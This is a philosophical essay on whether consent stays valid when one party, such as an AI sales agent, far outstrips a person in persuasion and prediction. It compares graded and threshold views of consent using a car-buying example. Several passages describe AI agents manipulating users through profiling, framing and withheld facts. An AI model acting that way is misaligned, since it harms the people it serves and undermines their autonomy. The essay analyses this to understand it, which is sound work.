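# Does consent lose validity gradually or collapse when the other party is far more capable?

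## Valid consent, and what a gap in capability could do to it

Consent is permission for something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. For example, a surgeon needs a competent patient's permission to operate, and without it the operation is an assault. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of the legal scholar Peter Westen's book on consent, writes that consent turns trespasses into dinner parties and batteries into football games. Philosophers usually explain this change through rights and duties. A person has a right that others not touch his body or belongings, and others have a matching duty not to. When he consents, he waives the right and releases them from the duty. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, trace this mechanism through American contract law, data privacy, employment, plea bargaining and international treaties.

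These consent practices developed among humans, whose abilities to persuade and predict one another differ only within limits. A highly capable AI system might far exceed those limits. Does consent given to such a system gradually lose validity as the capability gap widens, or does it stay fully valid up to some point and then become invalid?

Even valid consent only releases the other party from a duty owed to the person who gives it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines someone who asks to borrow a car to catch a flight. The owner agrees, so the borrower no longer owes the owner a duty to leave the car alone. Taking it might still be wrong overall if the trip is trivial and the owner's family badly needs the car that week. The question about capability gaps therefore concerns the duty owed to the person who consented, not whether the act is wise or fair to third parties.

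### Assent and valid consent

David Enoch's *Flawed Consent* starts from the observation that saying "I consent" is neither necessary nor sufficient for consent's moral effect, since people often consent tacitly and often say yes without permitting anything. Hurd discusses an American example from 1891, *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* A woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants waiting for smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, not realizing that the doctor was about to inject her. He had every outward reason to think she agreed. On Hurd's reading, he still violated her rights, though blamelessly, because she had never chosen the injection.

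Theorists disagree about whether an invalid yes should count as "consent". Westen calls it "factual consent" when a victim gives in at knifepoint, but denies that it has any legal effect. Hurd replies that coerced consent is not consent at all, since it gives the attacker no right to anything. The word "assent" avoids this dispute because it covers any yes, spoken or signalled, whether or not it has moral or legal force. Valid consent is assent that succeeds in giving permission.

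On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out for medicine, a person must be competent, informed and acting voluntarily for their consent to be valid. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, expand these three conditions to five by splitting information into what the asker discloses and what the giver understands, and by adding the outward token of consent.

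Competence is the ability to understand, weigh and decide a particular matter, and a person can have it for one matter but not another. Bromwich and Millum imagine a man with moderate dementia who cannot grasp the purpose of an early-stage drug trial but knows what giving blood involves. They find it odd to stop him from deciding about giving blood because he cannot decide about the trial. Competence does not require good choices either. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) defend a right to decide foolishly and hold that everyone above the critical level has the same decision-making rights, although no human being is completely autonomous.

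On DeGrazia and Millum's account, whether consent meets the information condition depends partly on how the person asking for it uses what she knows. In their example, Diego has a sore neck and agrees to let a friend crack it, and the friend innocently twists too far. In a second version, an osteopath makes the same offer, knowing that the twist is unsafe and hoping to gain business. Diego understands exactly as much in both cases, yet most people would say that he validly consented to the friend's twist but not to the osteopath's, because the osteopath used knowledge he lacked to control his decision. DeGrazia and Millum conclude that the person asking for consent must disclose whatever she knows about the act, has reason to think relevant to the decision, and thinks the other person would reasonably expect to hear. The person giving consent need only understand that he is consenting, how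 he signals it, and what he is allowing. Other writers require more understanding.

Voluntariness is freedom from controlling influence. Threats and lies can destroy it, honest argument does not, and manipulation falls somewhere between. In another of DeGrazia and Millum's cases, a cancer patient refuses chemotherapy, and his doctors send in a young colleague who reminds him of the daughter he never had. She laughs at his jokes and scolds him gently, and he agrees to the treatment. DeGrazia and Millum think the manipulation wrongs him to some extent but his consent is still valid, because he keeps his options and his information. The Stanford entry treats the effect of mild manipulation as an open question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. This uncertainty is a problem because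 the distinction matters most when the other party is very persuasive.

### What the gap does to each condition

Suppose Ruth, a competent adult, wants a used car, and a seller asks her to agree to a price of £9,000. Her valid consent would permit the seller to take the money. The seller may be better at persuading people than she is at resisting persuasion (persuasive asymmetry), and it may predict her responses much better than she can predict its actions (predictive asymmetry).

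Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, breaks these advantages down for conversational AI agents. One, which he calls strategic asymmetry, is persuasive, since an agent may have a better command of sales tactics, negotiation and the psychology of bias than any human salesman. Several others are mainly predictive. The agent may hold a profile of the customer, read emotion in her face and voice, and remember which approaches worked on her last month, while she learns nothing comparable about the agent. Rosenberg's illustration also involves a car. A man wearing augmented-reality glasses overhears a couple in a coffeehouse praising their new vehicle, unaware that the couple is a simulation. When his attention rises at the mention of the engine, the couple starts talking about performance. Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, because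 the system repeatedly exerts influence, measures the reaction and adjusts. The scenario is not an experiment, but it shows how an agent could use prediction to choose an argument and persuasive skill to deliver it.

Ruth's competence seems unaffected by any of this. She understands prices and payments as well with a brilliant seller as with her neighbour. DeGrazia and Millum tie competence to understanding and reasoning about the rights one is waiving, and a £9,000 payment is no more complicated when a cleverer party asks for it. Their account therefore offers a reply to the objection that competence varies with the task and that dealing with such a seller is a harder task.

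The information condition is different, because the duty to disclose depends on what the asker knows. A neighbour selling his old car has no idea which fact would make Ruth refuse. A system that predicts her well might predict that she would refuse at once if she learned that her mother's wheelchair will not fit in the boot. By DeGrazia and Millum's test, the system then has reason to think the fact relevant, though it is debatable whether Ruth would reasonably expect to hear it. A seller who can predict the buyer better therefore has a duty to disclose more, but can also identify more precisely which facts to withhold to get her to agree.

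Even if the seller tells Ruth everything, it still chooses the order, tone and timing. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems with humanlike manners, calls this stealth influence. It describes this as working through framing, sequencing and emotional weighting, without false statements, so the user does not notice being pressed towards a decision. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on social robots, concludes that however well informed a user is, she has not consented if the decision was never truly hers. That is hard to deny, but it is difficult to say when influence stops a decision from being hers. A good friend's advice also shapes what Ruth decides, and nobody thinks it takes the decision away from her.

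Predicting someone's choice without influencing it does not seem to make the choice less voluntary. Ruth's sister may know for certain that Ruth will pick the red one, but Ruth still seems to choose voluntarily. Even someone with a large advantage in both prediction and influence can leave it unused, and Diego's consent was spoiled because the osteopath used hers. Rival views of consent disagree about whether the size of an advantage can matter apart from its use.

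### Three views, one buyer, four sellers

On the graded view, consent loses validity by degrees as the gap in capability grows. On the personal threshold view, Ruth's consent is fully valid once her abilities reach a sufficient level, however capable the seller is. On the gap threshold view, her consent is void once the gap passes a certain size, however competent she is.

The capability gap, *g*, runs from 0 (the parties are equals) to 1 (the seller can foresee and steer everything Ruth does). The validity of her consent, *V*, also runs from 0 to 1. On the simplest graded view, *V* = 1 − *g*. On a gap threshold view with the threshold at 0.5, *V* = 1 below that point and *V* = 0 above it. On the personal threshold view, *V* does not depend on *g*, and *V* = 1 if Ruth is competent, which she is. Suppose she now deals with four sellers in turn.

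| Seller | Gap (*g*) | Graded view | Gap threshold view | Personal threshold view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour selling his own car | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Experienced salesman | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| AI sales agent with a profile of Ruth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| System that foresees nearly all her reactions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured a capability gap on a scale like this, and a single figure doesn't distinguish the ability to persuade from the ability to predict. The straight line and the cutoff at 0.5 are both arbitrary.

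Still, the pattern shows where the three views disagree. They hardly differ in the neighbour's case. Between the salesman and the sales agent, validity falls by 0.2 on the graded view and drops to 0 on the gap threshold view. At the far end, where a superhuman system would belong, those two views are close again, at 0.05 and 0, while the personal threshold view remains at 1. So anyone who cares mainly about very large gaps can postpone the question of whether validity declines gradually or collapses. The pressing question for such gaps is whether the other party's abilities affect validity at all.

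Much existing thought at least partly supports the personal threshold view. DeGrazia and Millum give equal rights to everyone above the threshold, and Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) found that ordinary people judge whether consent is valid by whether a person has the capacity for autonomous choice, not by whether she exercises it. But DeGrazia and Millum depart from the view by also requiring voluntariness, which a competent person can lack because of what someone else does. Israel (2024), in *Caring for Valid Sexual Consent*, objects that philosophers often look only at the abilities of the person who consents and overlook the conduct of the person who receives consent. He proposes requiring justified trust in the receiver, a condition that also concerns how the stronger party will behave, not how strong it is.

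The graded view is close to Levinson and Pozen's description of moral judgement. They write that, other things being equal, agreement carries less weight the more one party was pressured, which depends partly on the balance of power, and the more impaired or constrained her thinking was. The gap threshold view most resembles DeGrazia and Millum's treatment of voluntariness, on which control comes in degrees and invalidates consent once there is enough of it. But their threshold applies to control actually exerted. A defender of the gap threshold view has to explain why an advantage that the seller never uses should void Ruth's agreement, or argue that beyond a certain size nobody could have such an advantage without using it.

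### How degrees and thresholds can both be real

Both sides can be right about whether consent comes in degrees, because one view can describe autonomy and the other permission. Ruth can understand the deal more or less well, and the seller can press her more or less hard, with no natural stopping point on either scale. But permission has to settle what someone may do. The seller will either take the £9,000 or leave it in her account, and a partial permission would not help much in deciding which.

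A yes-or-no judgement can depend on something that varies by degree. Each glass of wine impairs a driver a little more, but the law still sets a limit. DeGrazia and Millum say that consent is either valid or not, while control is a matter of degree and the exact cut-off is a matter of judgement. Levinson and Pozen find the same structure in law, which mostly treats consent as all or nothing even though its quality varies among both valid and invalid agreements. One valid agreement may therefore deserve much more respect than another. The cut-off may also differ between cases, since the Stanford entry suggests that some medical interventions require more voluntariness than others.

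One objection is that any such cut-off must be arbitrary. The philosopher Alastair Norcross raises this worry in a related debate about whether utilitarians can derive right and wrong from better and worse. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that nothing prevents us from deriving absolute verdicts from gradable properties, and that Norcross has not shown that every choice of threshold must be arbitrary. If Lawlor is right, the same reply applies to consent, but it shows only that a threshold could be principled. Defending a particular threshold for capability gaps still requires a reason for setting it at 0.5 rather than 0.45.

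A more radical option is to hold that permission itself comes in degrees. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, argue that consent can be partially valid, in which case it weakens a duty without removing it. They reject what they call the standard picture, in which consent is either valid or invalid and valid consent removes the duty.

### Three things "collapse" can mean

People who say that consent would collapse when the persuader is superhuman may be making any of three claims. The moral claim is that validity itself drops to nothing, as it does between the second and third rows of the table under the gap threshold view. This claim concerns what the seller owes Ruth, and an experiment alone could not establish it.

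The factual claim is that people's ability to resist fails abruptly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes a "persuasive singularity", a point at which AI systems manipulate so effectively that human resistance becomes nearly impossible. Naming this possibility gives no reason to think that such a point exists. Resistance might just as well decline slowly or level off.

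A factual collapse would not settle the moral question either, since someone who believes in the personal threshold could insist that Ruth's yes is valid even when she had almost no chance of saying no. Nor would it refute the graded view. Suppose that validity equals Ruth's chance of turning down an offer that her own judgement rejects, and that this chance is 0.98 when the gap is 0.4 and 0.02 when the gap is 0.6. The graded view then gives validities of 0.98 and 0.02, which in practice are the same as the gap threshold view's 1 and 0. Validity can therefore fall in exact proportion to resistance and still drop sharply as the gap widens. Anyone who says that consent "loses validity gradually" needs to specify whether they mean gradually as resistance falls or gradually as the gap widens.

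The remaining claim is that nobody can any longer tell good consent from bad. *Situating Vulnerability* notes that decisions made under outside pressure and decisions shaped by the system itself both look like consent, so apparent consent is no evidence of autonomy. Suppose that, of a hundred buyers, fifty would buy the car on their own judgement and fifty would not. The neighbour gets signatures from forty-five of the first group and five of the second, so nine in ten signatures reflect the buyer's own judgement. A far more persuasive seller gets forty-five from each group. Half of these signatures are hollow consent, approval that meets the formal requirement but does not reflect the person's own judgement, and a signature no longer helps anyone tell which group a buyer belongs to.

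In that second case, forty-five people still used their own judgement to buy a car they wanted, and their consent may be as valid as it ever was. But a regulator could not tell which buyers they were from the ninety signed contracts alone. She would have to investigate what the seller knew about each buyer and how it used that knowledge.

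## Arguments that consent loses validity by degrees

Suppose the experienced salesman presses Ruth to sign for the £9,000 car. Her consent seems valid if she signs after ten minutes, but close to worthless if she signs after nine hours to make him stop. Any view with a sharp cut-off implies that one extra minute somewhere in between would take her consent from fully valid to invalid. That minute would barely change Ruth's state of mind, so it is hard to see how it could change so much about what the salesman may do.

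This is the argument from continuity. It applies equally to influence, such as flattery, and to ignorance, since the salesman could leave out one fact after another. It needs three premises: the factors that damage consent vary continuously, validity depends only on those factors, and a tiny change in them cannot produce a huge change in validity.

Two papers support the first premise. In *Coercion and Consent*, Konow (2014) proposes that we understand consent as our inferences about whether people agree, and holds that these inferences vary in fine degrees with several underlying factors. *Consent and Deception* defends the view that consent based on false information can be valid by degrees. It distinguishes more serious deceptions from less serious ones and holds that deception need not seriously undermine consent, in reply to the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who had argued that every deception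 that is consequential for sex is seriously wrong.

The second premise is weaker, as two cases in *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) show. In the first, a customer tells the owner of a struggling nightclub that unless he is let into the VIP area he will stop coming, which would lose the club $1,000 in profit. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. The owner gives in both times and acts just as voluntarily in each case, but his consent is valid only in the first, because the customer is entitled to stay away but not to slander him. So the amount of pressure cannot settle validity by itself. A defender of degrees could answer that legitimacy also comes in degrees, since rumours can be true, exaggerated or invented. That reply may work, but validity would then depend on legitimacy as well as pressure.

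The argument also leaves open the shape of the decline. Ruth's consent might stay fully valid for the first hour and then fall continuously to nothing over the next five minutes. Continuity is therefore no reason to prefer the straight line *V* = 1 − *g* to a curve that stays flat for a long stretch and then drops steeply.

### Bell's scale of consent

The law professor Tom W. Bell gives the most explicit theory of graded consent in *Graduated Consent in Contract and Tort Law* (2010). He ranks express consent (the person says or signs yes) above implied consent (her conduct suggests it), and implied consent above hypothetical consent (she would have agreed if someone had asked). The scale then continues through the same kinds of refusal in reverse order, ending with an express no. Bell thinks a transaction is more justified the closer it is to express consent.

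Bell's main example is a woman who contracts with a hospital for care during childbirth but crosses out one procedure, an episiotomy, on the paperwork. The doctor decides that only an episiotomy can save her from a life-threatening complication and performs it. When she sues, the doctor argues that any reasonable person would have agreed and that doctors customarily have authority to give emergency care. Bell thinks the doctor should almost certainly lose, because her express refusal outweighs the hypothetical and implied consent in his favor.

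The scale is useful when signals conflict like this, but it does not measure what a capability gap threatens. Ruth says an express yes to all four sellers, from her neighbour to the system that foresees nearly all her reactions, so all four agreements sit at the top. Agoraphilia's *Scale of Consent* (2007), an earlier blog post that set out the ranking, justifies the order on the grounds that people's actions are better evidence of their preferences than a theory of what they would do, so the scale ranks evidence. *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law* (Simons, 2026) treats actual willingness, a reasonable but possibly mistaken belief in it, and hypothetical consent as separate categories. On that scheme, the doctor who vaccinated a woman because she held out her arm had good evidence that she was willing, but her willingness was absent rather than weaker.

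Very good prediction could even reverse Bell's order. The most capable of the four sellers might learn more about what Ruth prefers from its model of her than from her hesitant "fine, then". If consent mattered only as evidence of her preferences, that seller would hardly need to ask. But if it didn't ask, it would be taking £9,000 she had never agreed to hand over, so her consent must do more than reveal her preferences.

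Bell's treatment of standard-form contracts comes closer to Ruth's problem. He says courts weigh the signature against signs that the signer would have refused, or did refuse by her conduct or afterwards. A court could likewise weigh Ruth's signature against the likelihood that she would have refused had she known about her mother's wheelchair. But consent may not be a matter of degree even in these cases. In a reply to a reader on Agoraphilia, Bell considered someone who agrees to sex without knowing that her partner has herpes. He concluded that, if mistake or misrepresentation applies, she never gave express consent.

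### Consent that makes a wrong less serious

Consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) supposes that boxing does so much harm that it is wrong even when both boxers agree to fight. Punching a consenting opponent would still be much less wrong than punching an unsuspecting stranger. Enoch takes this as evidence that consent comes in degrees. The example is better evidence that the effects of consent come in degrees, since the boxers' consent may be fully valid and the remaining wrong may have another source.

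Another of Enoch's examples counts more directly against an all-or-nothing view. A man hands over money because a thug threatens to beat him up. His consent gives the thug no right to the money, but he may be proud of having chosen the safest response for himself and others. Enoch argues that such pride makes sense only if paying was in some way the man's own act, so the threat did not make his agreement completely meaningless.

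Dougherty developed this idea into a theory in *Sexual Misconduct on a Scale* (2021), an article about minor coercion between two people. On his view, fully valid consent eliminates a wrong, partially valid consent makes it less grave, and fully invalid consent has no moral effect. This eases a difficulty in his 2019 article, which holds that duress of any strength invalidates consent if an illegitimate penalty moved the person to agree. Suppose the salesman threatens to spread a silly lie about Ruth unless she buys a £20 air freshener, and she pays to be rid of him. On the 2019 view, her consent is invalid, just as it would be if he had threatened to burn down her house. Partial validity lets us add that he wrongs her less by taking the £20 than he would by stealing it from her handbag.

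A parallel proposal in criminal law theory is that partly free consent can make an act less harmful and therefore less wrongful, so some sexual offences deserve a less serious label than rape. On this view, such consent does not partly justify the offender's act, but it makes the act less wrongful than one committed with no consent at all.

Other views can explain the same pattern without degrees of validity. Cave argues in *Boorish Sexual Pressuring and Significant Moral Risk* that pestering, wheedling and minor deceits always impose a morally problematic risk on the person under pressure. Someone who thinks consent is either valid or invalid could borrow this idea and say that more pressure means a higher chance of acting on invalid consent. Renzo's account has two types of consent, "ideal" and "defective", instead of a continuous scale. The two types rest on different interests in autonomy.

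### Bajaj and Tomlin's account

Dougherty uses partial validity to explain why some wrongs are worse than others. Bajaj and Tomlin go further and argue that partially valid consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. They reject the standard picture, on which consent can do this only by removing a duty altogether. Their case rests on two examples in which one person makes the threat and a different person receives the consent.

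In *Coercion to Perform*, an attacker tells a woman that he will kill her unless she has sex with a second man. The second man overhears, and nobody can stop the attacker. She agrees, and the second man has sex with her. In *Coercion to Consent*, the attacker demands only that she consent. Saying yes is enough to save her life, but the second man has sex with her anyway.

Bajaj and Tomlin agree with their opponents that the second man acts permissibly in *Coercion to Perform*, that he would have acted impermissibly if she had refused, and that he seriously wrongs her in *Coercion to Consent*. On the standard picture, her consent must then be valid in the first case and invalid in the second, although the same threat produced it in both. The cases differ only in whether the sex is necessary to save her life, and the consequences of an act do not usually determine whether consent to it is valid.

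Their own explanation is that her consent is at most partially valid in both cases, so it weakens the second man's duty without removing it. In *Coercion to Perform*, saving her life outweighs the weakened duty but not the full duty, which is why he must not act if she refuses. In *Coercion to Consent*, he has no such reason, so even the weakened duty forbids the act. It follows that someone who receives partially valid consent always needs some further reason to act.

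Since part of the duty survives, the second man wrongs the woman even when he acts permissibly. Bajaj and Tomlin count this as an advantage of their view, because the standard picture implies that the attacker forced her into fully consensual sex, which they consider a mistaken and insulting description. They think the second man should believe he did the right thing but also regret wronging her. They compare him with someone who promises a travelling friend not to worry her parents, whatever happens. If he learns that she is in serious danger and that her parents could help, he should tell them for her own good, even though his promise still holds.

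Two rival accounts are meant to show that the woman's consent in *Coercion to Perform* is fully valid. In *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Gerver (2021) argues that a third party's threat leaves consent valid if the recipient offers every option he has a duty to offer and no autonomy-reducing option he has a duty not to offer. Gerver calls this relative autonomy. It seems to distinguish the case from *Coercion to Consent*, where the second man should have let the woman say yes and then left her alone.

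Bajaj and Tomlin test this by changing the case so that he promises exactly that. He now offers her everything he should, so her consent to sex appears valid, but only on condition that he never acts on it. They compare this to lending someone your car on Tuesday provided that he does not borrow it on Tuesday. Gerver denies that the woman's consent is valid here, but Bajaj and Tomlin reply that Gerver's account gives no basis for denying it. Enoch objects instead that, on one reading, Gerver derives the validity of consent from what the recipient may do, whereas validity is supposed to explain why the recipient may do it.

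The other rival account is Dougherty's, from 2019. In his example, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she asks the bystander to do it. Dougherty thinks that her sincere request makes the bystander her agent, so he has her valid consent despite the threat. Bajaj and Tomlin object that consent does not normally require requesting the act or even wanting it to happen. If a visitor asks to come in and the owner replies coldly, "If you must", the visitor may enter. Bajaj and Tomlin think that consent removes a reason against an act, while a request adds a reason for it, so when consent given under threat removes only part of the reason against, the request can make up for the rest.

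The accounts give different verdicts when a coerced woman is undecided between sex and death but consents to sex that would save her life. She has requested nothing, so Dougherty must say that the act is impermissible. Bajaj and Tomlin say that it is permissible, which seems right. The teapot case is harder for them, because their view implies that the bystander still wrongs the owner a little by doing what she asked, even when she prefers to lose the teapot and says so.

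This is an instance of a more general objection, that partial validity takes control away from the person who consents, because she can make an act permissible but cannot fully release the person who performs it. Bajaj and Tomlin answer that the traditional view also removes an option, because it does not let her say "I consented and you wronged me." They add that control over who wrongs us cannot be the foundation of consent, since nobody could wrong us in this way unless the duties already existed. The first answer is weaker because the two lost options may not be equally valuable. Somebody asking for help under a threat may care much more about releasing her helper than about keeping a grievance against him.

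### How degrees produce a yes-or-no verdict

A duty weakened by partly valid consent can still determine whether an act is permissible. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a duty has weight 10 and a competing reason to act has weight 5. Without consent, the duty outweighs the reason, so the act is impermissible. Consent of validity 0.7 reduces the duty's weight to 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3, which is less than 5, so the act is permissible. Consent of validity 0.4 reduces it only to 6, so the act is still impermissible.

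If *D* is the weight of the duty, *R* the weight of the competing reason and *V* the degree to which the consent is valid, the act is permissible when *R* > *D*(1 − *V*), that is, when *V* > 1 − *R*/*D*. For a duty of weight 10 and a competing reason of weight 5, the cut-off is 0.5. A reason of weight 8 lowers it to 0.2, and one of weight 2 raises it to 0.8. If there is no competing reason, the act is permissible only with fully valid consent, as Bajaj and Tomlin's account requires. If the reason outweighs the full duty, the act is permissible without any consent.

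If we assume the straight line *V* = 1 − *g* for Ruth's four sellers, the remaining duty is 10 × *g*.

| Seller | Validity | Remaining duty | Permissible if *R* = 2 | Permissible if *R* = 5 | Permissible if *R* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.9 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experienced salesman | 0.6 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI sales agent | 0.4 | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| System that foresees nearly all her reactions | 0.05 | 9.5 | No | No | No |

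When *R* is 5, the graded view permits and forbids the same sales as a gap threshold at 0.5, but the two views disagree about what each seller owes Ruth. On the gap threshold view, the salesman owes her nothing further once she has agreed. On the graded view, he may make the sale, but a duty of weight 4 remains and he wrongs her to that extent.

The graded view also handles the one extra minute better. A tiny change in validity can still make a permissible act impermissible, but only where the remaining duty and the competing reason are almost equal. The duty weighs 4.99 when validity is 0.501 and 5.01 when it is 0.499, so a seller just on the wrong side has made a very small moral mistake. If validity has a sharp threshold, the duty jumps from 0 to 10 there. The continuity argument is an objection to that jump, which the graded view avoids while still determining which acts are permissible.

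### Objections to degrees

One objection is that permission must be binary, because the seller either may take the money or may not. But degrees of validity can still settle what someone may do, because they affect the strength of a duty, and comparing that duty with other reasons gives a definite verdict. Ownership is harder to explain this way. After the sale, the £9,000 has to belong to somebody, and it would be odd to say that 40% of it had become the seller's because Ruth's consent was 0.4 valid. A defender could reply that the degree of validity affects the remedy. Enoch's list of consent's possible effects includes whether one person owes another compensation, and how much. If Ruth's consent was weak, the seller might keep the money but owe her a partial refund or a longer period in which to change her mind. Enoch also cites the legal philosopher Michelle Madden Dempsey for the position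 that consent's moral effects come in degrees while its legal effects are either-or.

A second difficulty is that nobody can measure the validity of Ruth's consent and find that it is 0.4. Defenders can reply that rankings are often enough. Her consent to the neighbour is more valid than her consent to the sales agent, so a seller with a weak reason to proceed should be more cautious in the second case. Threshold views also require a judgment about where someone stands on a scale, and misjudging a case near the threshold leads to a larger error. But rankings do not always settle whether to proceed. If we know only that validity lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the remaining duty lies between 3 and 7, and a competing reason of weight 5 could be stronger or weaker than that duty. There is also no agreed way to weigh a little more pressure against a little more ignorance.

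When people say that consent is "weaker" under pressure, they may only mean that they are less sure it is valid. Suppose consent is either fully valid or void, and there is a 70% chance that Ruth's is valid. The expected weight of the remaining duty is 3, the same as if her consent were definitely 0.7 valid, so beforehand the seller should act the same way in either case. Afterwards, if her consent was 0.7 valid, he has certainly wronged her slightly, but if it was either valid or void, he has wronged her completely or not at all. Similarly, half of the ninety signatures collected by the very persuasive seller are hollow, which gives him 45 valid agreements and 45 void ones rather than ninety half-valid ones.

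Perhaps the most troubling worry about partial validity is that it gives the stronger party an excuse. A seller who has manipulated Ruth could say that her consent was partly valid and that the car was good for her anyway. Bajaj and Tomlin's account rules out the simplest version of this excuse, because partial consent never suffices and the wrong remains even when the act is permissible. They also say that a recipient whose own threat produced the consent may not act on it. Still, a persuasive seller could use the formula to defend itself by overstating either the validity of the consent or the strength of its competing reason. A system that knows far more about Ruth's finances and needs than she does can usually produce a plausible reason why the purchase benefits her. On the standard picture, the seller has less room for such excuses, since a benefit to Ruth cannot make up for consent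 that fails.

The opposite problem arises in mild cases. If every bit of pressure or ignorance reduces validity, then even the neighbour wrongs Ruth slightly, and nearly everyone who has ever sold anything has slightly wronged the buyer. Enoch warns that theories of coercion could similarly imply that almost all consent given in an unjust world is invalid. The best answer is that validity stays at 1 under ordinary imperfections and begins to fall only when they become serious. This is enough for Bajaj and Tomlin's argument, which concerns severe coercion. But such a view still contains a threshold, at the point where the decline starts.

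### When the persuader also receives the consent

Bajaj and Tomlin's central cases involve three people: one who consents, one who influences that decision, and one who receives the consent. The AI sales agent both influences Ruth and asks for her consent, either for itself or for the company that runs it. That difference removes most of the permission that partially valid consent might otherwise give.

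The second man in *Coercion to Perform* has a compelling reason to act because he cannot stop the attacker. An attacker who demands sex for himself cannot appeal to that reason, because he could save the woman's life by not killing her. Bajaj and Tomlin accept the general view that consent in such a case is invalid and that the attacker may not act on it. Dougherty's account gives the same result, because it holds that a request can authorize someone to act only in circumstances beyond his control. Dougherty points out that if a victim could direct the behaviour of the person threatening her, she would have him withdraw the threat.

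The same reasoning applies to a persuader. If the sales agent has lowered the validity of Ruth's consent by withholding a fact or pressing on a weakness, it can usually raise that validity again by disclosing the fact or giving her a week to think. The benefits of the sale do not justify acting on weak consent when the agent could first obtain better consent, since buying a used car is not an emergency. Dougherty's use of partial validity to grade wrongs between two people still applies here. It lets us say that a seller who flatters Ruth wrongs her less than one who deceives her about the brakes, even if neither may take her money.

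Separating the two roles would not necessarily help the company. Kiener (2021) holds that a third party's coercion invalidates consent only if the consent was "obtained by" coercion, and not if coercion "merely motivated" it, so the validity of the consent depends on the recipient's own behaviour. Enoch reaches a similar conclusion about a bodyguard hired by a man who is afraid of a thug. The bodyguard may normally keep his fee, but not if he is working with the thug. Enoch thinks degrees of consent are useful again in the intermediate case, where the bodyguard makes little effort to end the threats because they are good for business. A car dealer who rents a persuasive system from another firm and avoids asking how it gets customers to sign is in much the same position.

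However, these accounts are about threats, and persuasion need not involve any. Dougherty considers only penalties for refusing, and assumes that the person threatened has accurate beliefs about what will happen if they refuse. He suggests extending his principle to offers by asking whether the person would have a legitimate complaint about receiving the offer. If we extended it to persuasion, we would ask whether Ruth has a legitimate complaint about how the seller influenced her decision. She would have one if the seller exploited her worry about her mother, but probably not if it explained the warranty unusually well.

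That test concerns what the seller does with its advantage, so it does not support *V* = 1 − *g*, on which a larger advantage lowers validity even if the seller never uses it. A defender of the graded view, like a defender of the gap threshold, still has to show that more capable parties inevitably exert more objectionable influence. One of Dougherty's cases suggests that the influence need not be deliberate. A man has a reputation for smashing the glasses of people who refuse to be pinched, and someone who has heard this lets him pinch them. The consent is invalid whatever the man intends, and even if he has said nothing, because he really would smash the glasses and so violate the other person's rights. But Ruth faces no threat of that kind from a seller's reputation for being very persuasive.

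## Arguments that consent is valid above a threshold

A patient who reasons well enough can validly consent to an operation, even though her surgeon knows vastly more about it and may reason better than she does. Few people think the surgeon's greater knowledge makes her consent invalid. The personal threshold view applies the same reasoning to Ruth and every seller she might meet.

### Competence as a level to be reached

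Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave this idea an influential form in their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. They argue that a person acts autonomously when she acts intentionally, with understanding, and free from controlling influence. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and hardly anyone has either completely, so Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial autonomy, which means enough of both. They also distinguish two senses of "informed consent". In the first, a person autonomously authorizes something. In the second, she satisfies the rules set by a hospital or legislature, which she can do without autonomously authorizing anything, as in hollow consent.

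Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, defends setting the threshold at what an ordinary adult can manage, and she relies on a moral premise instead of data about how competent people are. She argues that ordinary people are the ones who give shape and meaning to their lives, so a standard that only an unusually gifted minority could meet would defeat the purpose of asking for consent. She also points out that the doctor's task is to work out which treatments make sense, while the patient's is to judge how much pain, risk and time in hospital matter to her. A patient deciding about a spinal fusion needs to know how likely it is to help and what could go wrong, but not how it works. Schöne-Seifert thinks an ordinary person can grasp this if the doctor explains it properly.

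This is a good reason to think that Ruth need not be as capable as her seller. She isn't doing the seller's job, and only she can say what the car is worth to her. But Schöne-Seifert adds that a patient, as a layperson, also has to judge whether the expert is trustworthy. A very persuasive party could impair that judgement even if the patient still understood the risks and benefits.

Bromwich and Millum give a different reason for a threshold. They think people have the power to consent because it is good for them to direct their lives by their own values. Anyone who can value things can get some of this good. Valuing something requires the ability to believe it is worthwhile, have emotions about it that one regards as fitting, and treat it as a reason for acting. A toddler banging a drum wants to make noise but doesn't yet value anything in this sense, whereas a typical eight-year-old does.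 More sophisticated people may get more good out of running their own lives, but Bromwich and Millum set the threshold at the lowest point where a person can get any. This threshold is less arbitrary than a cut-off at 0.5, because it marks where an ability begins rather than an increase in it. It also depends only on the person consenting, since Ruth still values things when she deals with a cleverer seller.

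### Equal standing among people of unequal ability

Thresholds also explain how adults who differ greatly in ability can have equal rights. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, bases equality on what he calls a range property. Some points inside a circle are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. In the same way, people can have more or less of the capacities that make someone a moral person and still be equally moral persons. If the threshold for deciding about one's own life were 0.4, three adults with abilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95 would all have the same right to decide. If the strength of the right were instead proportional to ability, the third adult's claim to run her own life would be almost twice as strong as the first adult's claim to run his, and she might also start to have a claim to run his life.

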